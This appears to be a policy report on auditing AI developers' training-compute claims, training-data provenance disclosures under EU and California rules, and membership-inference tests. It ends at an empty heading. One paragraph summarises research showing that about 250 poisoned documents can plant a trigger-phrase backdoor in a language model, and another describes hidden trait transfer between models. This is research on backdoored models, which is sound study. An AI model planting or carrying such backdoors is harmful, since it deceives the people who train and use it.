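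The Commission offers this formula for some large "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few subnetworks. For these models, P should be the number of active parameters, as Erben and colleagues recommend. A hypothetical model with 600 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, would take 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. With the full parameter count, the formula would give 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

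The formula also needs another term for reinforcement learning, because the model generates many attempts and may learn from only some of them. If G is the number of tokens it generates during training, a better approximation is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D + 2 × P × G

A model that generates ten tokens for each one it learns from uses 26 operations per parameter per training token, more than four times what the simple formula gives. The gap was far larger for AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained to play the board game Go by having it play against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and about 10^11 to learn from it, so a total based only on learning would leave out more than 99% of the computation.

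The hardware method captures such compute automatically, provided it runs on chips the developer controls, but it can't separate training from other work on the same chips. The architecture method can assign operations to each technique, but an auditor needs details of the design and data that developers often regard as secret. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators ask for both, and prefer the hardware method if regulators can have only one.

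### Llama 3.1 405B, calculated twice

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a dense language model it released in 2024, for outsiders to apply both methods. The model has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The architecture method gives:

6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta also reported 30.84 million hours of use on Nvidia H100 chips, with utilisation of roughly 40%. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so the hardware method gives:

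3.084 × 10^7 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The second estimate is about 16% higher than the first. Nearly half of the difference comes from computation that the simple formula leaves out. Language models compare tokens with one another, which takes more computation when the text is long, and about 5% of Llama's training used very long texts. Erben and colleagues report that a more detailed calculation, which includes these comparisons, gives 4.06 × 10^25. An average utilisation of 37% instead of 40% would account for the rest of the difference.

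Post-training can't explain much of the gap. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning on worked examples took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of the pre-training total. The figure of 30.84 million chip-hours is also plausible. If all 16,384 of Meta's chips ran throughout, training took about 78 days, within the two to four months that large training runs usually take.

The agreement is close, but Llama is an easy case because it is dense, its post-training was small, and Meta published the inputs. Those inputs all come from Meta, so the calculation shows that the company's figures are consistent with each other, not that they are true.

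### What a 30% margin allows

The European Commission lets providers use any method to estimate training compute, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must also document their assumptions. One reason for the margin is that a provider may have to estimate the total before training is complete. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, lists the margin among the details the Commission specified in the final version.

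For Llama the margin makes no practical difference. A provider that reported 3.8 × 10^25 would be allowed a true total between about 2.7 × 10^25 and 4.9 × 10^25, a range that includes the hardware estimate and lies far above the EU threshold of 10^25. But for a model reported at 8 × 10^24, the range extends to 1.04 × 10^25. If a provider reports a figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25, the model may or may not have exceeded the threshold, even if the provider has done everything the Commission asks.

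The freedom to choose a method makes this worse. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models for which developers had published enough information, and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Suppose a provider gets 8.5 × 10^24 from the architecture method and 1.19 × 10^25 from the hardware method, which is a difference of exactly that size. It has an obvious incentive to prefer the first. Erben and colleagues would require it to report both and take the geometric mean, the square root of their product, which is 1.006 × 10^25 and just above the threshold. (In their annex they recommend the harmonic mean instead, which gives 9.9 × 10^24 and takes the model below it again.)

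An auditor would do better to find out why the methods disagree, because no averaging rule can resolve a case this close. The gap could come from a missing stage of reinforcement learning, in which case the true total is near the higher figure, or from an overestimate of utilisation, in which case it is near the lower one.

Small omissions may also add up. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations if together they change the total by less than 5%. Erben and colleagues would let a provider certify that its minor techniques use less than 20% of the total, without listing the compute each one uses. That saves much paperwork for a model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is well above the 10^25 threshold. If the reported figure is 9 × 10^24, however, an auditor should ask for the list, because omitted compute could bring the total above the threshold.

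### Estimates from outside the company

Most developers publish fewer inputs than Meta did. Researchers at Epoch AI apply the same two formulas to these developers' models and guess the missing inputs. Erben and colleagues, one of whom works on Epoch AI's estimates, cite its 2022 finding that the two methods typically agree, differing by at most a factor of two, even when some inputs are guesses. This is encouraging, but the agreement is weak evidence of accuracy if both methods rely on the same mistaken assumption.

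Estimation errors grow quickly when outsiders know little about a training run. Suppose a company says only that it trained a model on 100,000 H100s. If the run took 60 days at 20% utilisation, the total was about 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. If it took 120 days at 60%, the total was about 6.2 × 10^26. Using 8-bit numbers could double the higher figure, so the plausible range covers a factor of about twelve. OpenAI's statement about Astra's chips supplies only one of the four inputs to the formula. There appear to be no public estimates for the leading closed models of 2026, and even a careful one would have a wide range.

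The growth of post-training has made training compute even harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* puts pre-training at 90–99% of the total when the EU drafted the AI Act, so outsiders who estimated only pre-training would have missed at most a tenth. They can no longer assume the gap is that small, and developers disclose even less about post-training than about pre-training.

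Outsiders can also estimate training compute from a model's performance. Under the scaling law L = a × C^(−b), compute is proportional to the loss raised to the power −1/b. If b is 0.05, that power is −20, so a 1% error in the loss changes the compute estimate by about 22%, and a 5% error changes it by a factor of about 2.7. Developers seldom publish the loss, so researchers would have to infer it from test scores, which adds more error. Better algorithms and distillation also make this method overestimate compute. Erben and colleagues suggest using it mainly to find outliers. A model that performs unusually well for its declared compute would get a closer look, and the explanation might be an unreported training run or distillation from a capable model.

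### If the developer isn't honest

A developer that wants to avoid the duties that apply above a threshold could understate a run or not declare it. Comparing its hardware and architecture estimates offers some protection against understatement. Erben and colleagues would treat a difference of more than ten times as evidence that something is wrong. But if a developer halves both its reported chip-hours and tokens, the two estimates will still agree, and both will be half the true figure.

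Records held by other companies are harder to falsify. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented, how they were connected and for how long, because it needs this for billing and maintenance. Tens of thousands of chips joined by a fast network for several weeks suggest a large training run. Multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed and the rental time gives an upper limit on how much computation the customer could have done with them. If this limit is far above the declared total, the developer has to explain what else it did with the chips. Measurements of data traffic between the chips can narrow the range of possible totals.

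Cloud records have serious gaps, however. A developer could divide a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP equally between three suppliers, so that each would see only a third of it. Some developers own their data centres or belong to the same company as their cloud supplier, so there is no independent record. The EU also has a jurisdiction problem, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues. Although cloud records already exist, using them to check compute declarations on any scale would take new laws or voluntary cooperation. Erben and colleagues suggest starting modestly, by having developers ask their cloud suppliers to confirm the developers' compute figures as evidence of compliance.

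Purchase records set a similar upper limit for chips that the developer owns. An auditor can also compare the declared compute with the price of the run. Erben and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, and computation has been getting cheaper by a factor of roughly 1.35 a year. A developer that declared 8 × 10^24 FLOP but paid $70 million for the run would need to explain why it spent more than ten times the estimated price.

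Auditors can also check a compute figure against electricity use. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the 30.84 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B would come to at most 21.6 gigawatt-hours for the chips alone. Cooling and other equipment would add to that. If Meta had declared only a quarter of the hours, a meter at the data centre might have exposed the difference. However, meter readings don't separate training from answering customers' questions, and inefficient chips use more power for the same arithmetic. The Act already requires developers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption, but an auditor would also want the electricity supplier's readings, because the documented figure comes from the developer.

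### Accounting for every chip-hour

The developer's training logs contain more detail than any of these outside records. They can show when each job started and stopped, which chips it used, how many tokens it processed and how the model's error fell. An auditor can compare the logs with the supplier's records and try to account for all the chips, including any not used for the declared run.

Suppose a developer has 20,000 H100s for 180 days, or 86.4 million chip-hours. It logs 30 million for the declared training run, 25 million for experiments, 20 million for serving customers and 5 million as idle time. That leaves 6.4 million unexplained. At 40% utilisation, those hours would be enough for another 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

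The 25 million hours of experiments may deserve even more attention. The counting rules exclude failed and exploratory runs, so a dishonest developer has an incentive to label some real training as experiments. The supplier's records would still match the logs, because the chips did run for those hours. To detect this, an auditor would have to check whether any weights or private data from the supposed experiments went into the final model.

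Complete logs for a large cluster are also unwieldy. Erben and colleagues estimate that some hardware fails about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 chips, and suggest that regulators accept averages instead of a log for each chip. Averages are sensible for a routine report, but an auditor investigating a suspicious report should be able to choose some days or machines and see the full records, because averages can hide a run on a small part of the cluster.

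### Re-running part of the training

An auditor who doubts the logs can rerun part of the training. Computer scientists call this proof-of-learning, and Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) helped bring it into discussions of how to enforce rules on large training runs.

The developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters at intervals during training, and records the data and settings it used between them. It gives the auditor a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint, so the developer can't alter them later without detection. The auditor then chooses some intervals at random. For each one, a trusted computer loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps and compares the result with the later checkpoint. If they match, the auditor has good evidence that the developer's account of that interval is accurate.

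Random selection keeps the cost down. If a fraction f of the intervals is false and the auditor checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false interval is approximately:

1 − (1 − f)^k

If one interval in ten is false, 20 checks have an 88% chance of finding at least one false interval, and 44 checks have a 99% chance. For a run the size of Llama's, divided into 1,000 equal intervals, 20 checks would take 2% of the original computation, or about 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP. This would take roughly 22 days on 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. Few auditors have that much computing power of their own, and borrowing the developer's chips would weaken the test.

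Random checks are better at finding invented work than hidden work, and a developer trying to stay below a threshold has a reason to hide work. The auditor therefore also has to confirm that the checkpoints form an unbroken chain from random starting parameters to the model the developer released. Otherwise the developer could train a model in secret for months and present the result as its starting point. Even a complete chain doesn't reveal computation used to generate training data with a separate model. Chips may also round numbers slightly differently when they repeat a calculation, so the auditor has to accept small differences, which a skilled forger might exploit.

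The method also requires access to the weights and training data, which developers guard closely. It appears to remain a research technique, with no public case of a frontier developer letting an outside auditor re-run part of its training.

### Evidence from the chips

Chips could produce evidence that the developer can't easily edit. In attestation, a chip signs a statement about itself with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the statement came from that chip. Some commercial AI chips already sign statements about their identity and internal software, mainly so that customers can trust a rented machine with confidential data. These statements prove which chip is running and in what configuration, but not how much training it has done.

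Shavit proposed a much more ambitious system. As Erben and colleagues describe it, chips would log their own activity, regulators would regularly inspect the logs, and officials would track the chips through the supply chain. If the system covered every large chip, a developer would find it hard to understate a training run's compute or hide the run, even by splitting it between several sites. The system would miss chips that owners bought before it began, smuggled past inspectors or obtained from a manufacturer that didn't take part. Owners might also tamper with the hardware.

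Erben and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the technology for such a system wasn't yet available, and that full use would take a joint effort by governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and developers. An auditor can't rely on it now. Estimates from a model's performance and reports from employees could also expose understated and undeclared runs, but the estimates are imprecise and the reports depend on somebody coming forward. The proposal is still worth pursuing because chip logs would record the computation directly.

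### Finding undeclared runs

To find an undeclared training run, a regulator has to look for the people and machines that could have carried it out, because every method for checking a declared run starts from the declaration. One proposal is to make cloud companies identify customers who rent more than a certain amount of computing power, much as banks identify their customers to prevent money laundering. The Biden order included a limited version, which required American cloud companies to identify foreign customers training highly capable models and report them to the government.

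The same order required companies to report clusters with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. A cluster one tenth that size would have been exempt, but at 40% utilisation it could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. The reporting rule suited the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which the smaller cluster would need more than nine months to reach. A regulator enforcing the EU's threshold would have to search for much smaller clusters, of which there are many more.

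Regulators could also map large clusters using company announcements, chip sales and satellite images. Researchers have started doing this, and Erben and colleagues cite a count of 31 confirmed clusters under construction for 2025. Such a map would show which companies could carry out a large run and so help regulators decide whom to question, but owning a cluster isn't evidence of having used it for training. Covert monitoring would also be intrusive, and Erben and colleagues suggest reserving it for developers already suspected of persistent fraud.

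Employees may be a better source. They could know that the company divided a run between two suppliers, or recorded part of the training as an experiment, long before an outsider had reason to look. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and Erben and colleagues recommend secure channels for such reports from staff at developers and cloud companies.

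## Data provenance: what developers record and disclose

Data provenance is the record of each training item's history. A claim about training data can cover billions of such items, whereas a compute claim comes down to one number. A full record for one item gives its source, how and when the developer collected it, what rights or consent the developer had, and what filtering or editing changed it before training. It also gives the item's lineage, meaning any earlier data or models from which it derives.

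The record for a newspaper article might show that the developer's crawler, a program that visits and copies web pages, took it from the paper's website on 3 May 2025. It might also show that the site's robots.txt file, which lists pages crawlers should leave alone, allowed this, that the developer had no licence, and that a filter removed the readers' comments. If another model then turns the article into ten question-and-answer pairs for training, each pair needs a record that names the model and links back to the article. Otherwise the developer could truthfully call the set "synthetic" without disclosing that it came from a newspaper article.

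Knowing where data came from does not establish its quality. A developer may know exactly where a medical forum's posts came from, and the advice in them may still be wrong. Provenance also does not settle copyright liability, though it supplies facts that a court needs. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), the outcome depended on how Anthropic had obtained the books it used. The American judge William Alsup held that training a model on books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that this did not excuse Anthropic for building a library of pirated copies.

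### Why a safety assessor needs the record

If a developer says it removed dangerous virology from its training data, an assessor has to know which sources were filtered, because one unfiltered collection of papers added in post-training could put the knowledge back. Assessors can also use provenance records to check where personal data may have entered and whether a collection contains the questions in a capability test. Sometimes a problem can be found only by inspecting the data itself. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) point out in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* that the public knows about child sexual abuse material in one widely used image dataset only because outside researchers could look inside it.

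Attackers may also plant text for a crawler to find. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that about 250 poisoned documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. The number stayed roughly the same for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Those models were much smaller than frontier ones and the planted behaviour was simple, but the experiment suggests that an attacker doesn't need to control a large share of the training data.

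Records of which models generated the training data matter because a model trained on another model's outputs can acquire traits that a reader wouldn't notice in the text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a student model on them. The student came to prefer owls too. The effect appeared when teacher and student shared a base model, and largely vanished when they didn't. An assessor who read the numbers would have found nothing wrong, and would have needed to know which model wrote them. The same record would show whether a developer had trained on outputs copied from a competitor's model, whose flaws and safeguards the developer may know little about.

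### What providers must publish in the EU

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model in the EU, including open-source models, must publish a summary of the model's training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format for this summary, which covers all stages of training, from pre-training to post-training.

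| Part of the form | What the provider publishes | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider, model names, EU release date, any model it modifies | Parameters and training compute |
| Overall data | One of three size bands for each medium; types of content, languages, latest collection date | Exact totals and the share from each source |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large dataset; a general description of the rest | Names of smaller datasets |
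| Licensed data | Whether it has commercial licences, and for which media | Licensors, works and terms |
| Other private datasets | Names that are already public; otherwise a general description | Names that aren't public |
| Crawled data | Crawlers and their behaviour, dates, types of site, top 10% of domains by amount of content | Individual pages and the other domains |
| User data | Whether it used any, and from which services | Amounts |
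| Synthetic data | Names of the generating models on the market; a description of others | Prompts and amounts |
| Other sources | A description, for example of scanned books or paid human work | Names and amounts |
| Processing | Measures to respect opt-outs and remove illegal content | Technical details of the filters |

The size bands group very different models together. Maynard, who keeps a dataset of published summaries, compared 11 of them. Six were in the top band for text, including those for xAI's Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5 and an open model with only three billion parameters. The other five were in the middle band, which starts at 1 billion tokens. OpenAI also put Astra in the top band.

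A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of the combined size of all public datasets used for the same medium, so at most 33 datasets per medium can qualify. A developer that used 8 trillion tokens of public text could leave unnamed any dataset of up to 240 billion tokens, equivalent to more than two million books of 100,000 tokens each.

The rule for crawled websites is more demanding. Developers must list the top 10% of domains they took text from, so a developer that used 30 million domains would have to list three million. Smaller companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. An illustrator's small personal site would probably still not be on the list. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers answer when a rights holder asks about an unlisted domain.

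The form is more useful to people seeking to enforce their rights than to safety assessors. Its section on filtering concerns illegal content, such as terrorist material or images of child abuse. Textbooks on growing viruses are legal, so a developer can complete the form properly without saying whether it kept them in its training data. The form also does not cover test questions or checks for poisoned data.

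### California's law and the private file

California's AB 2013 covers more kinds of AI systems than the EU form but requires less detail. Under *Civil Code section 3111*, it applies to generative AI systems released since 2022 and offered to Californians, whether or not they are general-purpose. Developers must post a high-level summary of their datasets, with twelve items that include the sources or owners, the rough number of data points, and the collection period. They must also state whether the data includes personal information or copyrighted material, whether they bought or licensed it, and when they first used it. The EU form has no separate field for several of these facts, notably personal information, but AB 2013 sets no threshold for naming a dataset and requires no list of crawled domains.

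Conventus Law, a legal publisher, notes that the statute doesn't define "high-level", provides no compliance mechanism and has no provision on trade secrets. Disclosures may therefore contain little detail. Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* bases the claim in its title on the document's formatting, which resembles Claude's output. This is a guess about authorship, and the contents could be accurate even if it is right. Johnston's broader complaint is that Anthropic and its peers aren't taking the law seriously.

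The EU also requires a fuller, non-public file. Under Annex XI of the AI Act, a provider must document the type and provenance of its data, how it obtained and selected the data, the number of data points, its cleaning and filtering methods, and its measures to detect unsuitable sources and bias. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, can request the file. It is much closer to what an auditor needs, though describing a filter doesn't show that the filter worked. Providers of open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless their model has systemic risk.

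### Three published summaries

For months after the EU duty to summarise training content began in August 2025, the largest developers published no summaries on the EU's form. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found only brief descriptions of training data from OpenAI, Google and Mistral. Many more summaries appeared around August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty. OpenAI followed the form for GPT-6 Astra, as did Anthropic for Claude Opus 5 (*Public Summary of Training Content*, 2026) and Google for the Gemini 3 Pro family (*Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models*, 2026).

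| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets named | Common Crawl | Common Crawl | None |
| Crawling period | March 2013 to May 2026 | March 2024 to July 2026 | Gives a knowledge cut-off of January 2025 |
| Websites crawled | Types of site | Types of site, and endings such as .com | Types of site |
| Sources of synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed models | Unnamed models | Gemini 3 family and unnamed models |

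None of the three lists the domains it crawled. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August that no provider had done so, although the form requires it. The lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, also found that most providers name Common Crawl without giving the version. Common Crawl publishes dated snapshots, so with the version an outsider could look up which pages a developer might have used. (The developer's filters might still have removed any of them.)

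Outsiders can check a few of the statements developers make about data collection. OpenAI says its crawler, GPTBot, is designed to respect robots.txt. A newspaper that blocked GPTBot in that file can search its server logs for later visits. Anthropic makes a similar claim about ClaudeBot, and Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the company's assurance that website operators can easily identify the crawler's visits. Server logs can show that a crawler identified itself and ignored robots.txt, but not whether the developer got the same articles from a data supplier.

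The summaries are more useful to an auditor as a source of questions. OpenAI's crawling period starts in March 2013, more than two years before the company existed, so either someone else collected the oldest material or the dates mean something different. OpenAI also ticked "No" when asked whether it had trained on users' interactions with the AI model, but "Yes" for its other products and services, where it described interactions with ChatGPT and Codex. Perhaps it regards ChatGPT as a product and not a model, but the first answer alone would mislead a reader. On commercial licences, it added a third box, "Other", to the two provided.

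Anthropic is vaguer about synthetic data. It says that speech-to-text, language and vision models generated some of it, but doesn't name them. It also reports that part of the corpus comes from "acquired physical texts". An auditor couldn't tell from that phrase which books Anthropic scanned, or how many. Google uses one summary for a family that runs from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, so an auditor can't tell which data went into which model. The first version is dated July 2026, but it was due by November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro reached the EU market.

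Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, developed a method for grading such documents. They split the form into 242 small checks, score each as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, and average the scores, with more weight on important checks, into one grade for transparency and another for usefulness. In January 2026, the document for Apertus, an open Swiss model, scored highest of five, with 93% for transparency, and the one for Microsoft's Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33%. Where the form asks about public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. However, the document wasn't labelled as an EU summary, and Microsoft may not have meant it as one.

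AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* applies the same method to later summaries. By early December 2026, the lab had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. The AI Office is looking into the missing summaries. The lab gave Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+, and Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C. The highest grades went mostly to small or open projects, which shows that a developer can fill in the form well, although open projects have fewer secrets to protect.

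A summary can get a good grade without being true. One person scored each of the first five summaries and a second verified the scores, but neither could compare the answers with the training data. Bria AI, which reported using only licensed data, got high marks partly because the form requires so little information about licences.

### Licences that are wrong at the source

Even a conscientious developer may have a false record because it copied the error from another source. In *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their creators and recorded each one's sources, licence and lineage. They compared the licences with the labels on popular hosting sites. The sites gave no licence for more than 70% of the datasets,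 and more than half of the labels they did give were wrong. Tracing the datasets by hand cut the share without a known licence to around 30%, and the true terms were often stricter than the label.

A dataset's licence may be recorded correctly and still not reflect the restrictions on its source content. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024) audited nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences themselves, but over 80% of the source content in widely used datasets carried restrictions on commercial use. If someone collects videos from a site that forbids commercial use and releases the collection under a permissive licence, an auditor who checks only that licence will miss the restriction.

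Permission to use web text can change over time. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) examined 14,000 web domains behind common training datasets. It found that within a year, new robots.txt restrictions had closed off about 5% of the text in C4, a large public web dataset, and 28% of the text from its most important, actively maintained sources. A page open in March 2023 may have been closed by March 2024, so auditors can't tell from a record without a collection date whether the developer had permission.

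### Publication or secrecy

Rights holders' best argument is that they can't enforce a right without knowing when someone has infringed it. EU law lets them opt their works out of text and data mining, but a photographer who has done so can't tell from a list of site types whether a developer complied. The photographer may have to sue to find out, even though the developer could check by searching its own files. California's law offers little more help. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, notes that the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

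Developers reply that the choice of data is a large part of what they sell. Many use similar chips and model designs, so a rival that learned a company's data sources and their proportions could save years of expensive experiments. Publication can't be undone if a court later finds that the disclosure law went too far. A detailed list would also help anyone who wanted to plant poisoned text in those sources.

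xAI made the commercial argument in court when it sued to block AB 2013. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), it called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public". It also argued that the law violated its right to free speech. In March 2026, as Brittain (2026) reports in *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, a federal judge refused to suspend the law because xAI hadn't shown that it was likely to win. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "distinct possibility" that it would. An appeal court heard the case on 18 November. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, thought the judges appeared sceptical of xAI, but by the end of the month they hadn't published a decision.

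Whitmer and Rashkovich compare AB 2013 to a law requiring an ingredient label. The comparison works for a general summary of training data, since a label lists ingredients without giving the recipe, but it works less well for the detail rights holders want, which is closer to the recipe. Trade secrecy is a good reason not to publish the exact data mix, but a poor reason to withhold it from an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

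### Inspecting the data under confidentiality

American copyright cases have already produced a procedure for inspecting training data without making it public. During discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant evidence, a court can order a developer to open the data to the other side's lawyers and experts.

In September 2024, OpenAI and a group of authors suing it in California agreed on terms for inspecting its training data. OpenAI would put the data on a computer without an internet connection, in a secured room at its San Francisco office. Visitors had to sign a confidentiality agreement and leave recording devices outside. They could take notes but couldn't copy the data into them.

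In the case brought by *The New York Times* and other newspapers, OpenAI instead gave the newspapers two virtual machines (simulated computers on its own servers) with search tools. In November 2024, their lawyers and experts spent more than 150 hours searching for the newspapers' articles. OpenAI's engineers then erased search results from one machine. They recovered much of what was lost, but without the original file names and folders, so the newspapers couldn't use it to show where the copied articles had gone. OpenAI blamed a change of settings that the newspapers had requested. Whoever was at fault, an auditor who works on the developer's machines should have somewhere safe to store the results.

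Discovery in a lawsuit can establish far more than a public summary does. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the evidence showed that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, and had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion in a settlement covering about 480,000 works. The number of works is much smaller than the number of downloaded copies partly because many files were duplicates or lacked a timely copyright registration. Matching files to works required titles, identifying numbers and registration records, which a token count doesn't provide.

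A few developers may disclose details of their training data without a court order. Wan and colleagues found that IBM was the only one of the 13 companies in their transparency index to give outsiders enough detail to reproduce its training data, and the only one to give bodies such as auditors access to that data.

Inspection is limited because the developer decides which files to load onto the machine. To check that these files were the ones used in training, an auditor would have to compare their digital fingerprints with those the training program logged when it read its data. If the developer kept no such log, the auditor can try statistical tests on the finished model, but these give weaker evidence.

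No one can read 10 trillion tokens, which is 10 billion documents at 1,000 tokens each. If one in 10,000 documents contains hazardous biology, a random sample of 30,000 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. To have the same chance of finding one of 250 poisoned documents, an auditor would need to sample about 120 million. A good provenance record makes the search more manageable because the auditor can start with material from places where anyone can post, such as wikis and public code repositories.

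## Testing a model for traces of its training data

An auditor who can't inspect a developer's training data can still look for traces of it in the finished model. Each training text slightly changes the model's parameters, and some of these changes last. A document used only once in training usually leaves a trace too faint to identify. The evidence is much stronger when the auditor can test many documents together, or when the model can reproduce a long text word for word.

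### Membership inference

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) describes the simplest version, in which the tester picks a cut-off and classes every text with a loss below it as training data. Training reduces a model's loss on the training texts, so an unusually low loss on an article is some evidence that the developer used it.

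However, some texts are easy to predict even if the model has never seen them. A standard legal disclaimer will have a low loss under any good model, while a page of rare surnames may have a high loss even if the developer trained on it. A method called Min-K% tries to correct for this by looking only at the least predictable tokens:

score(x) = −(1 / |S|) × Σ log p(t)

Here S is the K% of tokens in text x to which the model gives the lowest probabilities, and p(t) is the probability of token t given the tokens before it. For a 100-token paragraph with K set to 20, the tester ignores the 80 most predictable tokens. The score is 3.0 if the model gives each of the other 20 a probability of 5%, and 4.6 if it gives each of them 1%. The lower score is better evidence that the paragraph was in the training data, because an unseen paragraph would probably contain a few words with very low probabilities.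 The tester needs grey-box access, which means access to some of the model's internal values (here, the probabilities) as well as its output.

The likelihood-ratio test is stronger and far more expensive. The tester trains many reference models, each on a random half of a large collection, so that about half of them have seen any given text. The tester then calculates:

ratio = P(loss | text in training data) / P(loss | text not in training data)

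If the audited model's loss on an article is four times as common among reference models trained on the article as among those that weren't, the likelihood ratio is 4. Comparing the two groups corrects for how hard the text is to predict, since every reference model is tested on the same words. But an auditor could hardly afford to train a hundred reference models at frontier scale.

### How well it works on language models

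Researchers usually summarise the results of these tests with AUC, the probability that a test rates a randomly chosen member of the training data as more likely to be in that data than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

Min-K% showed early promise, reaching an AUC of about 0.7 on a set of Wikipedia articles in which the members dated from before 2023 and the non-members from after. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, repeated the test on Pythia, a family of open models with public training data, using members and non-members from the same period. The AUC fell to about 0.5, no better than chance. They then replaced the older articles with equally old ones that Pythia's developers had kept out of training. The test still identified these as "members", with an AUC of 0.7, so it had been distinguishing old articles from new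 ones.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five methods on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, and none reached an AUC of 0.6 except on GitHub code. One reason for the poor results is that developers train on enormous collections and typically use each text about once. Another is that "unseen" texts are seldom entirely new. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the held-out Wikipedia articles also appeared in the training data.

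These tests needed little compute, and a stronger one might have done better. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. They used 128 reference models for each likelihood-ratio test. When they trained each model on one pass through a standard amount of data for its size, 20 tokens per parameter, the best AUC was 0.699, and for the largest model it was only 0.553. Ten passes through the data raised the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model from 0.573 to 0.797. Of the 1,000 texts the test marked most strongly as members, 287 were not in the training data.

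*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-controlled experiment so far. The researchers repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They assembled 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one from each pair to insert into the training data. The institute's own run, identical except for the inserted documents, gave them a near-perfect reference model. For documents the model had seen only once, comparison with the reference model gave an AUC of 0.767. But at a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members, it caught only 3.8% of members. Tests without a reference model had AUCs within 0.07 of chance (0.5).

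Detecting traces of training data is difficult partly because training on some documents improves predictions for similar ones. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues did not insert also became more predictable, by 0.042 per token on a logarithmic scale. An inserted paper gained only 0.023 more than its partner. An auditor who saw a model do well on a physics paper might therefore be seeing the effect of other physics papers.

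Repetition makes a document considerably easier to detect. Banaei and colleagues could detect most papers once the model had seen them somewhere between four and eight times. Later training weakens the trace, and documents from roughly the first sixth of the stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect. Post-training left 89% of the average effect in place. Small datasets used for fine-tuning are much easier to detect. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports detecting 66.3% of training-set members at a 1% false positive rate, though on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The best method in *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reached an AUC of only 0.68 across the pre-training, mid-training and post-training data of newer models, and curated mathematics was the easiest material to detect.

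### What a positive result is worth

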